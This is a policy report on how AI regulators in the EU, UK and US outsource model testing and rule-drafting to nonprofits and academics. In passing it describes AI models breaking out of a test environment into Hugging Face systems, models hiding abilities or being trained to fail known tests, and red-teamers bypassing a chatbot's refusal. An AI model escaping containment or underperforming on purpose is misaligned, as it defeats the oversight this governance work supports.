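# Academic and nonprofit groups as outsourced technical capacity for AI regulators

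## Why AI regulators rely on outside experts

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the European Union's AI law against the makers of the most capable AI models. It must judge, among other things, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it has hired nonprofits to help build the tests. Other governments also have universities, nonprofits and independent experts design and run tests, draft codes and standards, sit on panels, lend staff and check companies' claims about their own products.

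An AI regulator is a public body, such as the EU AI Office, with legal power to make, supervise or enforce rules on AI. An AI safety institute is also part of a government, but it tests and studies advanced AI, usually without power to impose rules. Outside expert groups are university teams, nonprofits and groups of independent experts that do technical work for a government without being part of it. In-house capacity is the staff, tools, money and model access that a public body controls itself.

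### What the technical work consists of

Much of the work is evaluation, which means structured testing of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how British government testers do this. They begin with a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could contribute to a harm. For a biological weapon, they work out where an untrained person would get stuck and whether a chatbot could help that person continue.

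The testers then ask the model many questions. A second language model marks the answers against rubrics that subject experts wrote, and the testers calibrate its marking against human scores. These automated tests need few resources and cover many topics, but the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. Specialists therefore also test the model by hand, a practice called red teaming. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), four experts in the institute's London office tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax in the spring of 2026. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. The slowest method is the human uplift study. Testers give some people AI help and others only existing tools such as internet search, then compare how well they do on harmless stand-in tasks.

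A light automated check takes one to two weeks, including quality control and reporting, and full red teaming with an uplift study can take several weeks more. The work requires microbiologists, machine-learning engineers, statisticians and people who know what real attackers have tried, and few public bodies employ all of them.

### Three public bodies compared

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to act against providers of general-purpose AI models, which EU law defines as models able to do a wide range of tasks. Under the AI Act, the Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models and obtain access to them (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101) (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect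 AI models, block market access*). Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, so the legislators expected some delegation from the start.

The evaluation unit behind these powers has 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Eight AI safety think tanks have asked the Commission to raise enforcement staff to 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026). That number is what advocates of enforcement want, and nobody has measured the need independently. Still, AI Founders seems right that with 36 people the Office will mostly react to complaints and cannot check companies systematically. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).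 Its spending is hard to compare with the British and American budgets because it is a department of the Commission, not a separate agency.

Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical staff a regulator needs but lacks a regulator's powers. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. By the spring of 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s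 ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. The government replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Many of those regulators lack resources, powers and technical AI expertise, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

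The American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In June 2025, according to NIST, the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since the autumn of 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. It has no regulatory powers, and companies work with it voluntarily. It is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent leader, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

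Congress has considered a bill that would give the centre more money, authorising $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody could yet say how much the centre needs. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. As a rough estimate, if one specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

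The European body that can fine companies has a small evaluation unit. The British team is much larger but depends on companies' consent. The US centre has neither the European body's powers nor the British team's funding.

### Why the skills are scarce inside government

Low pay, the explanation people usually give first, makes recruitment harder but not impossible. The UK AI Security Institute's advertisement for its top post, *Director AISI*, offers £100,000 to £162,500 a year to lead one of the largest government testing teams in the world. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute pays less than the private sector but has still brought strong technical people into government. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google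 DeepMind and Oxford.

Slow hiring may do as much damage. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. British law, however, normally requires fair and open competition for government posts. DSIT told the Commission, which enforces this requirement, that it could not find the necessary skills anywhere in government. From 2024, DSIT and the Commission tested "class approvals", which let the institute fill certain kinds of post without open competition as long as candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, raised the institute's allowance, and has since extended the method to other organisations. The shortage therefore results partly from administrative rules, which a government can change.

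Detailed risk models often draw on highly sensitive information about ways to cause harm and the people who might use them, so anyone who handles it must be vetted. Vetting can add weeks or months, and in the United States normally only citizens can hold a security clearance, which excludes many researchers in the field. Outside groups do not easily solve this problem, because their staff usually lack clearance too. The AI Security Institute counts the use of national security information as something only state testers can do.

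Computing is expensive for governments and universities alike. Obernolte warned the House committee that advanced AI research might end up happening only behind closed doors at large companies, and the committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put a shared national computing resource for researchers into law. Britain has paid for its own supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, but its planned AI Biosecurity Lab will combine £100 million of public money with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The lab will therefore draw a large part of its resources from companies whose models other parts of the government test.

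These delays are more harmful because AI develops so quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 59 days later, on 14 August; NIST lists both among the US centre's recent updates. An ordinary government recruitment round can take longer than a model generation lasts. The time to react to a dangerous capability is also shrinking. The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, matched the hacking skills of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

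Governments cannot directly buy access to the models, because the companies hold them. The British institute tests new models before release through agreements with developers, and ITPro's *Reports* quotes Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, calling such access "really, really unique" and shared only with the United States. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute lost this access in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and got it back 17 days later. Narayan had already said in August that the British government would consider a law requiring testing before release if that seemed useful.

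The EU has such legal powers, but an office can make little use of a power to demand documents if it does not know what to ask for. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the breach from a company blog post.

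Governments also have reasons other than staff shortages to use outside experts. The British institute argues that independent testers make companies' safety claims more credible, and that the science of evaluation improves when several groups work on the same problem. Nonprofits and foreign governments in turn use Inspect, free testing software that the institute wrote. Government bodies with their own testing staff still use outside groups for particular pieces of work. The US centre has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and its partnership with a company, Scale, produced a test of chemistry risks, which FedScoop covered in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A government with ample staff would probably still buy some of this work, but would be better able to judge its quality.

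### Delegation as a principal–agent problem

A government that relies on an outside expert group faces what economists call a principal–agent problem. The group (the agent) knows more than the government (the principal) about how well it has done the job, and it has aims of its own. The government therefore cannot fully observe how good the work is or whether the group acted in the government's interest.

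The quality of an AI test is unusually hard to judge. Suppose two groups test the same model for its ability to help with a weapon. One spends two days asking plain questions, and the model completes 20% of the tasks. The other spends three weeks giving the model extra training and software tools and bypassing its safeguards, and the model completes 60%. Both report honestly, but an official who sees only the first result cannot tell whether the model or the test was weak. The AI Security Institute admitted in its early lessons that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out anything close to a model's full abilities. A test can also overstate what a model can do, which happens when a group tunes its methods on the same tasks it later scores.

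A government that buys a bridge eventually learns whether it stands, but it may not learn for years that a test wrongly cleared an AI model. Even if an attack followed, investigators might never connect it with the test. Paying testers by results is therefore close to useless, and the government has to judge their methods instead.

An outside group's loyalty to the regulator can weaken without anyone being dishonest. The group may need the tested company's permission to use its models, hope for the next government contract, or hold firm views about which dangers matter most. Any of these can affect which risk it examines first and how it words an uncertain finding. The textbook principal-agent problem also has only two parties, whereas here a third, the company under test, often decides what the group gets to see.

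To oversee outside experts, governments can hire a second group to repeat the work, have their own staff rerun a sample, or require the experts to declare their interests. Each of these requires someone in government who can interpret the findings or disclosures, so the shortage of expertise that leads a government to delegate also weakens its control over the experts. Patients also rely on surgeons they cannot judge, but they have the protection of licensing, professional discipline and long records of outcomes. AI evaluation is too young to have much of any of these. The British institute itself thought the science too immature for independent tests to certify a model as safe.

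How serious the problem is depends on what the government hands over and on what terms. There are five main arrangements:

- Under a contract, a public body pays an outside group to build or run evaluations and receives tests, software or reports in return.
- In drafting, independent experts write the text of rules or guidance, such as the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.
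- In standard-setting, committees of standards organisations work out the technical detail that a law leaves open.
- Through advice and secondment, experts sit on panels, write scientific reports or work inside a public body for a limited time.
- In verification, a private organisation that the state has approved, or that a company has hired, checks the company's models or its safety claims.

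## Contracts for testing AI models

In spring 2025, more than a year before the EU AI Office could fine an AI company, the European Commission announced that it would pay outside groups to help it test AI models, at a planned cost of about €9 million. The Commission explained in its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032), that the Office needed contractors to carry out its enforcement tasks, in particular to assess the risks that general-purpose AI models pose across the EU.

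### The European tender and its winners

The Commission split the work into six lots that groups could bid for separately. Lot 1 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Lot 2 covers cyber offence, such as using AI to find security holes, and Lot 3 covers loss of control, where an AI system deceives people or escapes their direction. Lot 4 covers harmful manipulation, for example through persuasive conversations, and Lot 5 covers "sociotechnical" risks such as discrimination and threats to free speech. Lot 6 covers software and cloud support for testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using browsers and other tools.

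The formal call appeared on 10 July 2025 and bids were due on 25 August, according to a copy on the Romanian tender website licitatia.ro (2025). Bidders had 46 days, during the summer holidays. The first contractors started work in January 2026, about six months after the call.

A group of nonprofits and small specialist firms won the three-year contract for Lot 1. FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that researches AI safety, leads the group, according to its *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI does red teaming, SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI works on governance and risk models. They have three subcontractors: GovAI, a research centre that will help model threats; Nemesys Insights, which specialises in CBRN weapons; and Equistamp, which engineers evaluations. FAR.AI will also do red teaming as a subcontractor on Lot 4.

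Lot 5 went to a different kind of bidder, a consortium led by the consultancy Technopolis Group. Its partners are the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project runs until the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). The consultancy had already helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice for general-purpose AI.

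### From a risk model to a test

The contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office. From these they must produce a risk model, a set of scenarios and a threshold for each scenario. A scenario describes a particular way the harm could happen, and a threshold sets in advance which test result should cause alarm.

Suppose a workshop on biological weapons concludes that untrained people mostly fail because they cannot work out why an experiment went wrong. The test scenario is then a person without laboratory experience who asks a chatbot for help with a failed experiment. In a harmless stand-in task, 10% of such people succeed with internet search alone, and the workshop sets the threshold at 30%. If 35% succeed with help from a new model, the model exceeds the threshold, but it would have passed if the workshop had chosen 40%.

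The choice between 30% and 40% depends on how much risk the public should accept, so measurement alone cannot settle it. The Commission is therefore sensible to want its own officials in these workshops. But they will still find it hard to reject a threshold the contractors propose if they have no analysis of their own.

The Commission wants contractors to fit existing public tests into the risk model and to develop new tools that are "private to the Commission". SecureBio (2026) will do both, supplying its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, and writing further tests for threats that existing ones do not cover. It will also give questions to human experts, a step known as human baselining, so that models' scores can be compared with theirs.

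When a test is public, its questions and answers may end up in a model's training data, so that a high score reflects memory. For tests of dangerous abilities, the larger problem may be that a company wants a low score and could train the model to refuse or fail the known questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. Private questions let the AI Office check whether good behaviour on the public ones carries over to questions the developer has not seen.

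The contractors must also write a reference procedure and a reporting template for each risk. If these specify how long testers work, which tools the model gets and how hard testers try to bypass its safeguards, two groups testing the same model should no longer get results as far apart as 20% and 60%.

For difficult cases, the Commission can order red teaming and uplift studies. FAR.AI expects to deliver risk models and tests as well as assessments of the most advanced models, so the same organisations may help to define a danger, build the test for it and run that test. The contractors also brief the Commission regularly on new models, incidents, safeguards and techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The Commission learned of a serious AI breach from a company's blog post, so it clearly has a use for these briefings, although the contractors may have no better source of information.

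FAR.AI, SecureBio and Technopolis Group described their contracts in February 2026, when the work had barely begun, so their descriptions cover plans rather than findings. Detailed results may stay rare even once the work is well advanced, because publishing the questions would spoil the test.

### How a test result becomes evidence

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission will use tests in enforcement. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the AI Office gained its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

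To test a model, the Commission first adopts a decision specifying what access the company must provide, by what technical means and by when. The Commission can ask for much more than a paying customer gets: the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour), the computers that run it, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The company must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the test.

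The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would record the testers' work. Otherwise, the company could read the questions from a private test in its own records after its first use.

AI Office staff can run the contractors' tests themselves, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to run them. It can select these experts through an open call, from the AI Act's scientific panel of 60 specialists, or through a procurement procedure. Winning a contract to build tests does not automatically qualify a group to evaluate a company's model. The Commission must first consider whether the group shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, whether it has had contracts with any AI company in at least the previous 12 months, and whether it has evaluated models for the Commission before. The experts must declare their interests and protect confidential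 information. The company under test can object to them, and the Commission can dismiss them if serious doubts arise about their independence.

These conditions are sensible, but the Commission adopted them months after the contractors on Lots 1 and 5 had started work. A group that took on work for an AI company in the spring of 2026 might be able to keep building tests for the AI Office but face an objection if the Commission appointed it to run those tests. The conditions also reduce the supply of evaluators, because much of the experience in this young field comes from work for AI companies.

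If the Commission intends to fine a company, it sends its preliminary findings and gives the company at least 21 days to answer. The company receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted documents in the Commission's file under strict terms, and the Commission may require them to do so on its premises. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document whose disclosure would do too much harm. It does not have to disclose its own internal documents, though it may still use them to prove a violation.

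A dispute about test questions seems likely, because a company facing a large fine will want its experts to check whether the questions were fair and the marking correct. But once those experts have seen the questions, the AI Office can rely less on the test next time, even if everyone keeps to the confidentiality terms. The office could reduce this problem by using only part of a question bank in each case, but that requires a large bank, which costs more to build.

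A quick test could have its greatest effect before any fine. When the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding that the company has broken the law. Contractors with a prepared test could supply part of the evidence within days. The Office's known formal steps have so far been gentler. Mätzler reported that it headed its first letters to companies "Simple request for information". A good risk model can help officials decide what to ask in such a letter, even if nobody runs a test.

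### How many people the money buys

Lot 1 had a budget of €1.8 million in the first notice, according to SamuelK's *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025), a forum post by an employee of a company that helps bidders for EU contracts. The post's budgets for the six lots add up to €9.08 million, the total also given in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. By the July call, the estimated total had risen to €9.33 million. These are planned budgets, and the winners may have agreed to lower prices.

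Suppose that a specialist costs €150,000 a year, including overheads. Over three years, €1.8 million would then pay for four full-time specialists, shared among six organisations. The table applies the same assumption to every lot and lists the contractors named in the announcements by FAR.AI and Technopolis Group.

| Lot | Planned budget, spring 2025 | Full-time specialists for three years (illustrative) | Contractors in the two announcements |
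|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN weapons | €1.8 million | 4.0 | FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2.0 million | 4.4 | – |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | 4.0 | – |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 2.7 | FAR.AI (subcontractor) |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | 2.7 | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, academics from Leiden and Oxford |
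| 6. Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | 2.4 | – |
| Total | €9.08 million | 20.2 | |

The result depends more on the assumed salary than on the exact budget. Even if the whole €250,000 increase between the two notices went to Lot 1, the lot's budget would pay for only about 4.6 people. At a salary of €250,000 a year, which is not extravagant for someone an AI company would also like to hire, the original budget would pay for 2.4.

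Four people can do useful work, but they cannot test every important model thoroughly. If each works 45 weeks a year, they have about 540 working weeks over three years. If half of that time goes to workshops, test design and briefings, and a full evaluation takes all four people six weeks, they could complete 11 evaluations in three years, fewer than four a year. The UK's AI Security Institute, with its far larger staff, tested more than 30 models in about two and a half years. The European contractors will probably have to rely on automated tests for most models and save red teaming for a few.

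The contracts are still substantial compared with the AI Office's own staff. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and Stan counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. About 20 contractors would increase a unit of that size by more than half. They also bring skills that a public body could hardly employ all year round. The Office may need a radiological weapons expert for six weeks a year, and a consortium can provide one for exactly that long. But six organisations must spend part of a small budget coordinating with one another.

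### American and British alternatives

SecureBio's European contract is its second large government contract for biological tests, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A second government can use what a contractor learned while working for the first, without paying for the same basic research again. But if SecureBio has overlooked a threat, both governments may overlook it too.

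The US centre has a looser arrangement with OpenMined, which writes free software for working with confidential data. In March 2026 the two signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Under US law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a CRADA but cannot pay its partner. The partner can contribute money as well. OpenMined therefore does research with the centre and does not sell it a finished test.

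NIST's CAISI and OpenMined are studying how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test questions must stay secret, according to *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). They use OpenMined's program PySyft, which lets a researcher send code to a computer that the data's owner controls. The owner checks the code, runs it and returns only the result. If this worked for advanced models, a government could test a company's model without receiving a copy of it or showing the company the questions. NIST wants to use the research for voluntary standards and advice.

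Britain used an ordinary service contract for a much smaller job. On 2 October 2025, DSIT, the department that runs the AI Security Institute, hired SaferAI, the Paris group that is also in the Lot 1 consortium, to review the institute's risk assessment methods. The contract was worth £63,542.92, according to DSIT's *Justification* (2025), which would pay one specialist for roughly half a year at the salary assumed above. Outside review is one of the few ways a body with strong technical staff can find its own mistakes.

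The department awarded this contract without inviting competition. Despite its title, the notice explains this only as an "absence of competition for technical reason". The department had set weights for quality and price but received only one bid, so it had nothing to compare. SaferAI may well have been the best choice, since few groups specialise in AI risk assessment and a full tender for a job of this size might have cost more than it saved. But outsiders cannot tell from the notice's explanation whether officials looked for another reviewer. Officials could have named the skills they needed and the groups they considered without revealing anything sensitive.

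DSIT has also used a contract to avoid slow hiring. The institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review by outside experts. DSIT explained in its transparency notice of April 2025 that it needed an organisation to find, employ and pay the writers, designers and proofreaders. The contract, which DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) values at £720,000, went to Mila, a Canadian research institute that had helped deliver the earlier editions. Mila could employ specialists for a few months without creating civil service posts.

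The UK institute also gives research grants. Grants suit open questions, such as how to detect that a model is hiding its abilities. The researchers usually choose their own methods and publish what they find, so other scientists can check it. A regulator that needs a result on a particular model by a particular date is better off with a contract, because a grant-holder can reasonably spend two years on an idea that turns out not to work.

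### Where testing contracts fail

Few groups can bid for these contracts. SamuelK complained in July 2025 that AI tenders kept going to the same consultancies, which understood the paperwork but not AI, while AI safety groups did not apply. His company helps bidders, so he had a reason to encourage more bids, and the outcome of Lot 1 shows that specialists can win. In his advice to safety groups, he estimated that an organisation with fewer than 15 people needs a partner and that every bidder needs at least one significant earlier project. Groups from countries without access to the tender can take part only as subcontractors.

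Small groups respond by bidding together, which leaves fewer independent critics. If the AI Office doubts a test from Lot 1, it cannot get an independent opinion from any of the six organisations that share the contract. Nonprofits also compete with governments and technology companies for technical experts. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned that member states were losing these experts to technology companies that pay better, according to the Future of Life Institute.

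A good test is also hard to specify in advance. The Commission asks for "ad hoc and on demand services", and Technopolis Group promises a "technical compliance toolkit" as well as evaluations "as required". These phrases could cover a rigorous study or a few hundred multiple-choice questions. A buyer can reduce the risk of getting a weak test by fixing the method, including how many human experts provide the baseline, how many attempts the model gets, how much effort goes into bypassing its safeguards, and whether someone outside the team can repeat the result. The buyer should be more careful about fixing the content, because many tests that were hard for models in 2025 were easy a year later. A contractor could meet a 2025 specification exactly and still deliver a useless test in 2028.

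Keeping a test secret protects it but also makes its flaws harder to find. Academic researchers can find wrong answers and ambiguous questions in a public test within weeks, but only the contractor and a few officials will see a private one. Secrecy also hurts contractors, who cannot show their best work to the next customer. The AI Office has encountered this problem with evaluators who work inside AI companies for long periods with access like an employee's. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop, the office asks how to take confidential work into account when judging these evaluators' expertise, and what they should have the right to publish. For its own testing contracts, the office could let a second group with the necessary security arrangements inspect a sample of the questions.

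The AI Act has no end date, but the Lot 5 project stops in 2028 and Lot 1 is due to finish at about the same time. Contractors can hand over software and reports, but will find it harder to pass on what they remember, such as which questions gave misleading results, which tricks got past a model's safeguards, and why a workshop chose one threshold over another. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, with model testing among his subjects, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). One adviser cannot absorb the knowledge from all six lots, but officials can learn much of it if they attend the workshops and run the tests themselves during the contracts.

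Ownership matters most at this point. Keeping a tool "private to the Commission" prevents others from seeing it, but does not necessarily give the Commission the right to change it or give it to a new contractor. The Virology Capabilities Test existed before the European contract, and SecureBio, which sells similar work to other governments, has good reason to keep control of it. If the Commission demanded full ownership, contractors would charge more or keep their best material out of the project. A permanent right to run the tools, modify them and pass them to a new contractor would probably be enough. The Office would still need someone on staff who can maintain the code.

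## Independent experts as drafters of rules

Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI between the autumn of 2024 and July 2025. The code set out much of what AI companies would have to do, and the experts finished it before the AI Office hired contractors to test the companies' models.

The AI Act left independent experts a lot to fill in. It requires the makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but hardly says how. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, describe the dilemma behind this: a very specific rule goes out of date before it takes effect, and a vague one leaves companies guessing. Standards bodies normally supply the detail of EU product law, but they can take years, and the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply in August 2025, one year after the Act entered into force. Neither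 the European Parliament nor the member states had proposed a code of practice in their own versions of the law. The idea apparently came from a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation".

### Who held the pen

Article 56 of the Act (reprinted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*) tells the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice. The Office may invite model providers to take part, and civil society groups, academics and independent experts "may support the process". The article does not specify who drafts the codes. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, point out that no EU law regulates how codes of practice are drawn up, so the Commission could largely design the procedure itself. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*,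 the AI Office first leaned towards working behind closed doors, but after political and public pressure it opened the process and appointed independent experts to lead it.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (July 2024) invited applications to chair four working groups. The first would cover transparency and copyright, the second the identification and assessment of systemic risks, the third technical ways of reducing those risks, and the fourth risk management inside companies. The Office promised to select chairs based on their expertise, ability to do the job and independence. It appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

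The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the drafters' independence as "including absence of financial interests". This is a strict rule in a field where many experts own shares in AI companies or advise them. It does not exclude people who already hold firm views about which dangers matter most, but almost anyone able to draft such a text holds some views of this kind.

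The call invited experts to "volunteer" for weekly work, with intensive periods, expected to run from September 2024 to April 2025. The work continued until July. Someone with a university salary or a foundation grant can take that on much more easily than someone who relies on client work for income, so even a fair selection would have drawn on a narrow group.

Besides organising meetings, the AI Office appointed the chairs, decided who was eligible to take part, and proposed the list of risks from which the second working group started. The call also mentioned a contractor for logistics, and said that the Office and its contractors would work with the chairs "to ensure consistency", which suggests a role closer to editing than to logistics. Technopolis Group, which now leads the AI Office's contract on sociotechnical risks, was one of the firms that helped prepare the Code. The AI Board,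 which represents the 27 member states, heard from the chairs during the drafting and later assessed the Code with the AI Office.

### Three drafts in four months

Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the first plenary on 30 September 2024. According to CSIS, more than two-thirds were individual experts and academics, 4% were model providers and 21% were from other industry. Participants commented on the text but did not write it, and the chairs decided what to do with the comments. MediaLaws reports that each working group had about 300 members and that only ten preselected people could speak at a meeting, while the others answered polls or filled in forms.

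| Text | Published | Written submissions beforehand | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 427, in a public consultation | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures, with open questions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 354 | 66 pages of commitments and measures, with examples of performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 336 | 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk |
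| Final text | 10 July 2025 | A further round of comments | 12 commitments in three chapters, without performance indicators |

Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, about four on the second (over Christmas) and less than three on the third. If each of the 354 submissions on the first draft came from a different participant, about a third of the plenary responded in writing. MediaLaws argues that the schedule favoured large organisations with staff to spare. That seems right, and the short deadlines probably hurt small charities more than they hurt universities.

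The final text came ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May. It has three separately written chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the makers of the most advanced models, and it caused many of the disputes.

### How the list of systemic risks changed

A company that follows the safety chapter first identifies its model's systemic risks, so it may never test for a risk that is missing from the chairs' list. In the first draft, the chairs listed six. In the second, they split the list in two. Companies had to address "systemic risks" such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, while threats to fundamental rights and public security became "additional risks for consideration". According to Torchio and Goodger, critics objected that this made it optional to consider large-scale discrimination and contradicted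 the Act's own definition. The chairs kept the split in the third draft and gave the lower tier an even weaker name, "other types of risks for potential consideration".

The final text drops the two tiers but keeps part of the hierarchy, although Torchio and Goodger welcome the change as the end of it. According to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the chapter still names four default risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, including major accidents, child sexual abuse material and harm to mental health, the company itself analyses whether the risk is systemic. Civil society groups got the insulting label removed, but discrimination is still not one of the default risks that every signatory must assess.

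This short list suits companies, which opposed strict measures on risk in general, but their influence alone does not explain it. Many safety researchers consider weapons and loss of control the gravest dangers, and the AI Office had supplied the starting proposal. In an information box in the second draft, the Office suggested that the definition of systemic risk might belong in its own guidelines. The European Commission has since taken a broader view than the drafters. When enforcement began, it named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four default risks, and one of its six testing contracts covers discrimination and free speech.

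### External evaluation, whistleblowers and indicators

The first draft provided for independent experts to evaluate models before and after release, although the chairs left open who would qualify. Companies preferred to assess themselves, and industry argued that the Code should not go beyond the Act's explicit requirements. Civil society groups wanted compulsory external assessment. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025) describes an underlying, unresolved legal dispute over whether the Act already required external assessment or the drafters were adding it.

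The drafters kept the requirement in the final text that makers of new models with systemic risk let outside evaluators test them, with free access to the most capable versions. A company can skip this if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. It can also proceed if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, finds none, and accounts for the extra uncertainty. Because so few qualified groups exist, the second exception could matter as much as the first. Still, this is the clearest case in which civil society won against the companies' stated wishes.

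The first draft included protections for whistleblowers and a direct line to the AI Office. Torchio and Goodger report that the drafters removed the protections from the final text. Soder and Prović specify that the text still refers to the existing EU whistleblower directive, but that the directive probably does not protect employees outside the EU, such as those in the United States. Most of the people who build the leading models work there. The AI Office has since opened its own secure reporting tool, which lets American engineers send warnings but does not protect them against dismissal.

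The performance indicators also disappeared. Article 56 asks for them only "as appropriate", and the Commission accepted their absence because implementation had barely begun and the companies differed so much in capacity, according to MediaLaws. The AI Office needs more technical expertise as a result, because somebody has to judge whether a company's methods were good enough. An official without much technical knowledge could have checked the company's record against an indicator, such as a maximum number of days between finding a serious flaw and fixing it.

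### Access for companies

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, in addition to their seats in the plenary. An opinion piece in Euronews (2024) warned before the work began that companies would dominate the drafting this way. CSIS predicted that the "true, unfiltered interactions" would happen there. In April 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published a report that criticised this privileged access. Torchio and Goodger, who repeat its findings, also heard from experts inside the working groups that the Commission became much less open at around the time of the third draft. (They thank two organisations that campaign for strict AI rules for contributing to their paper, so they are not neutral either.)

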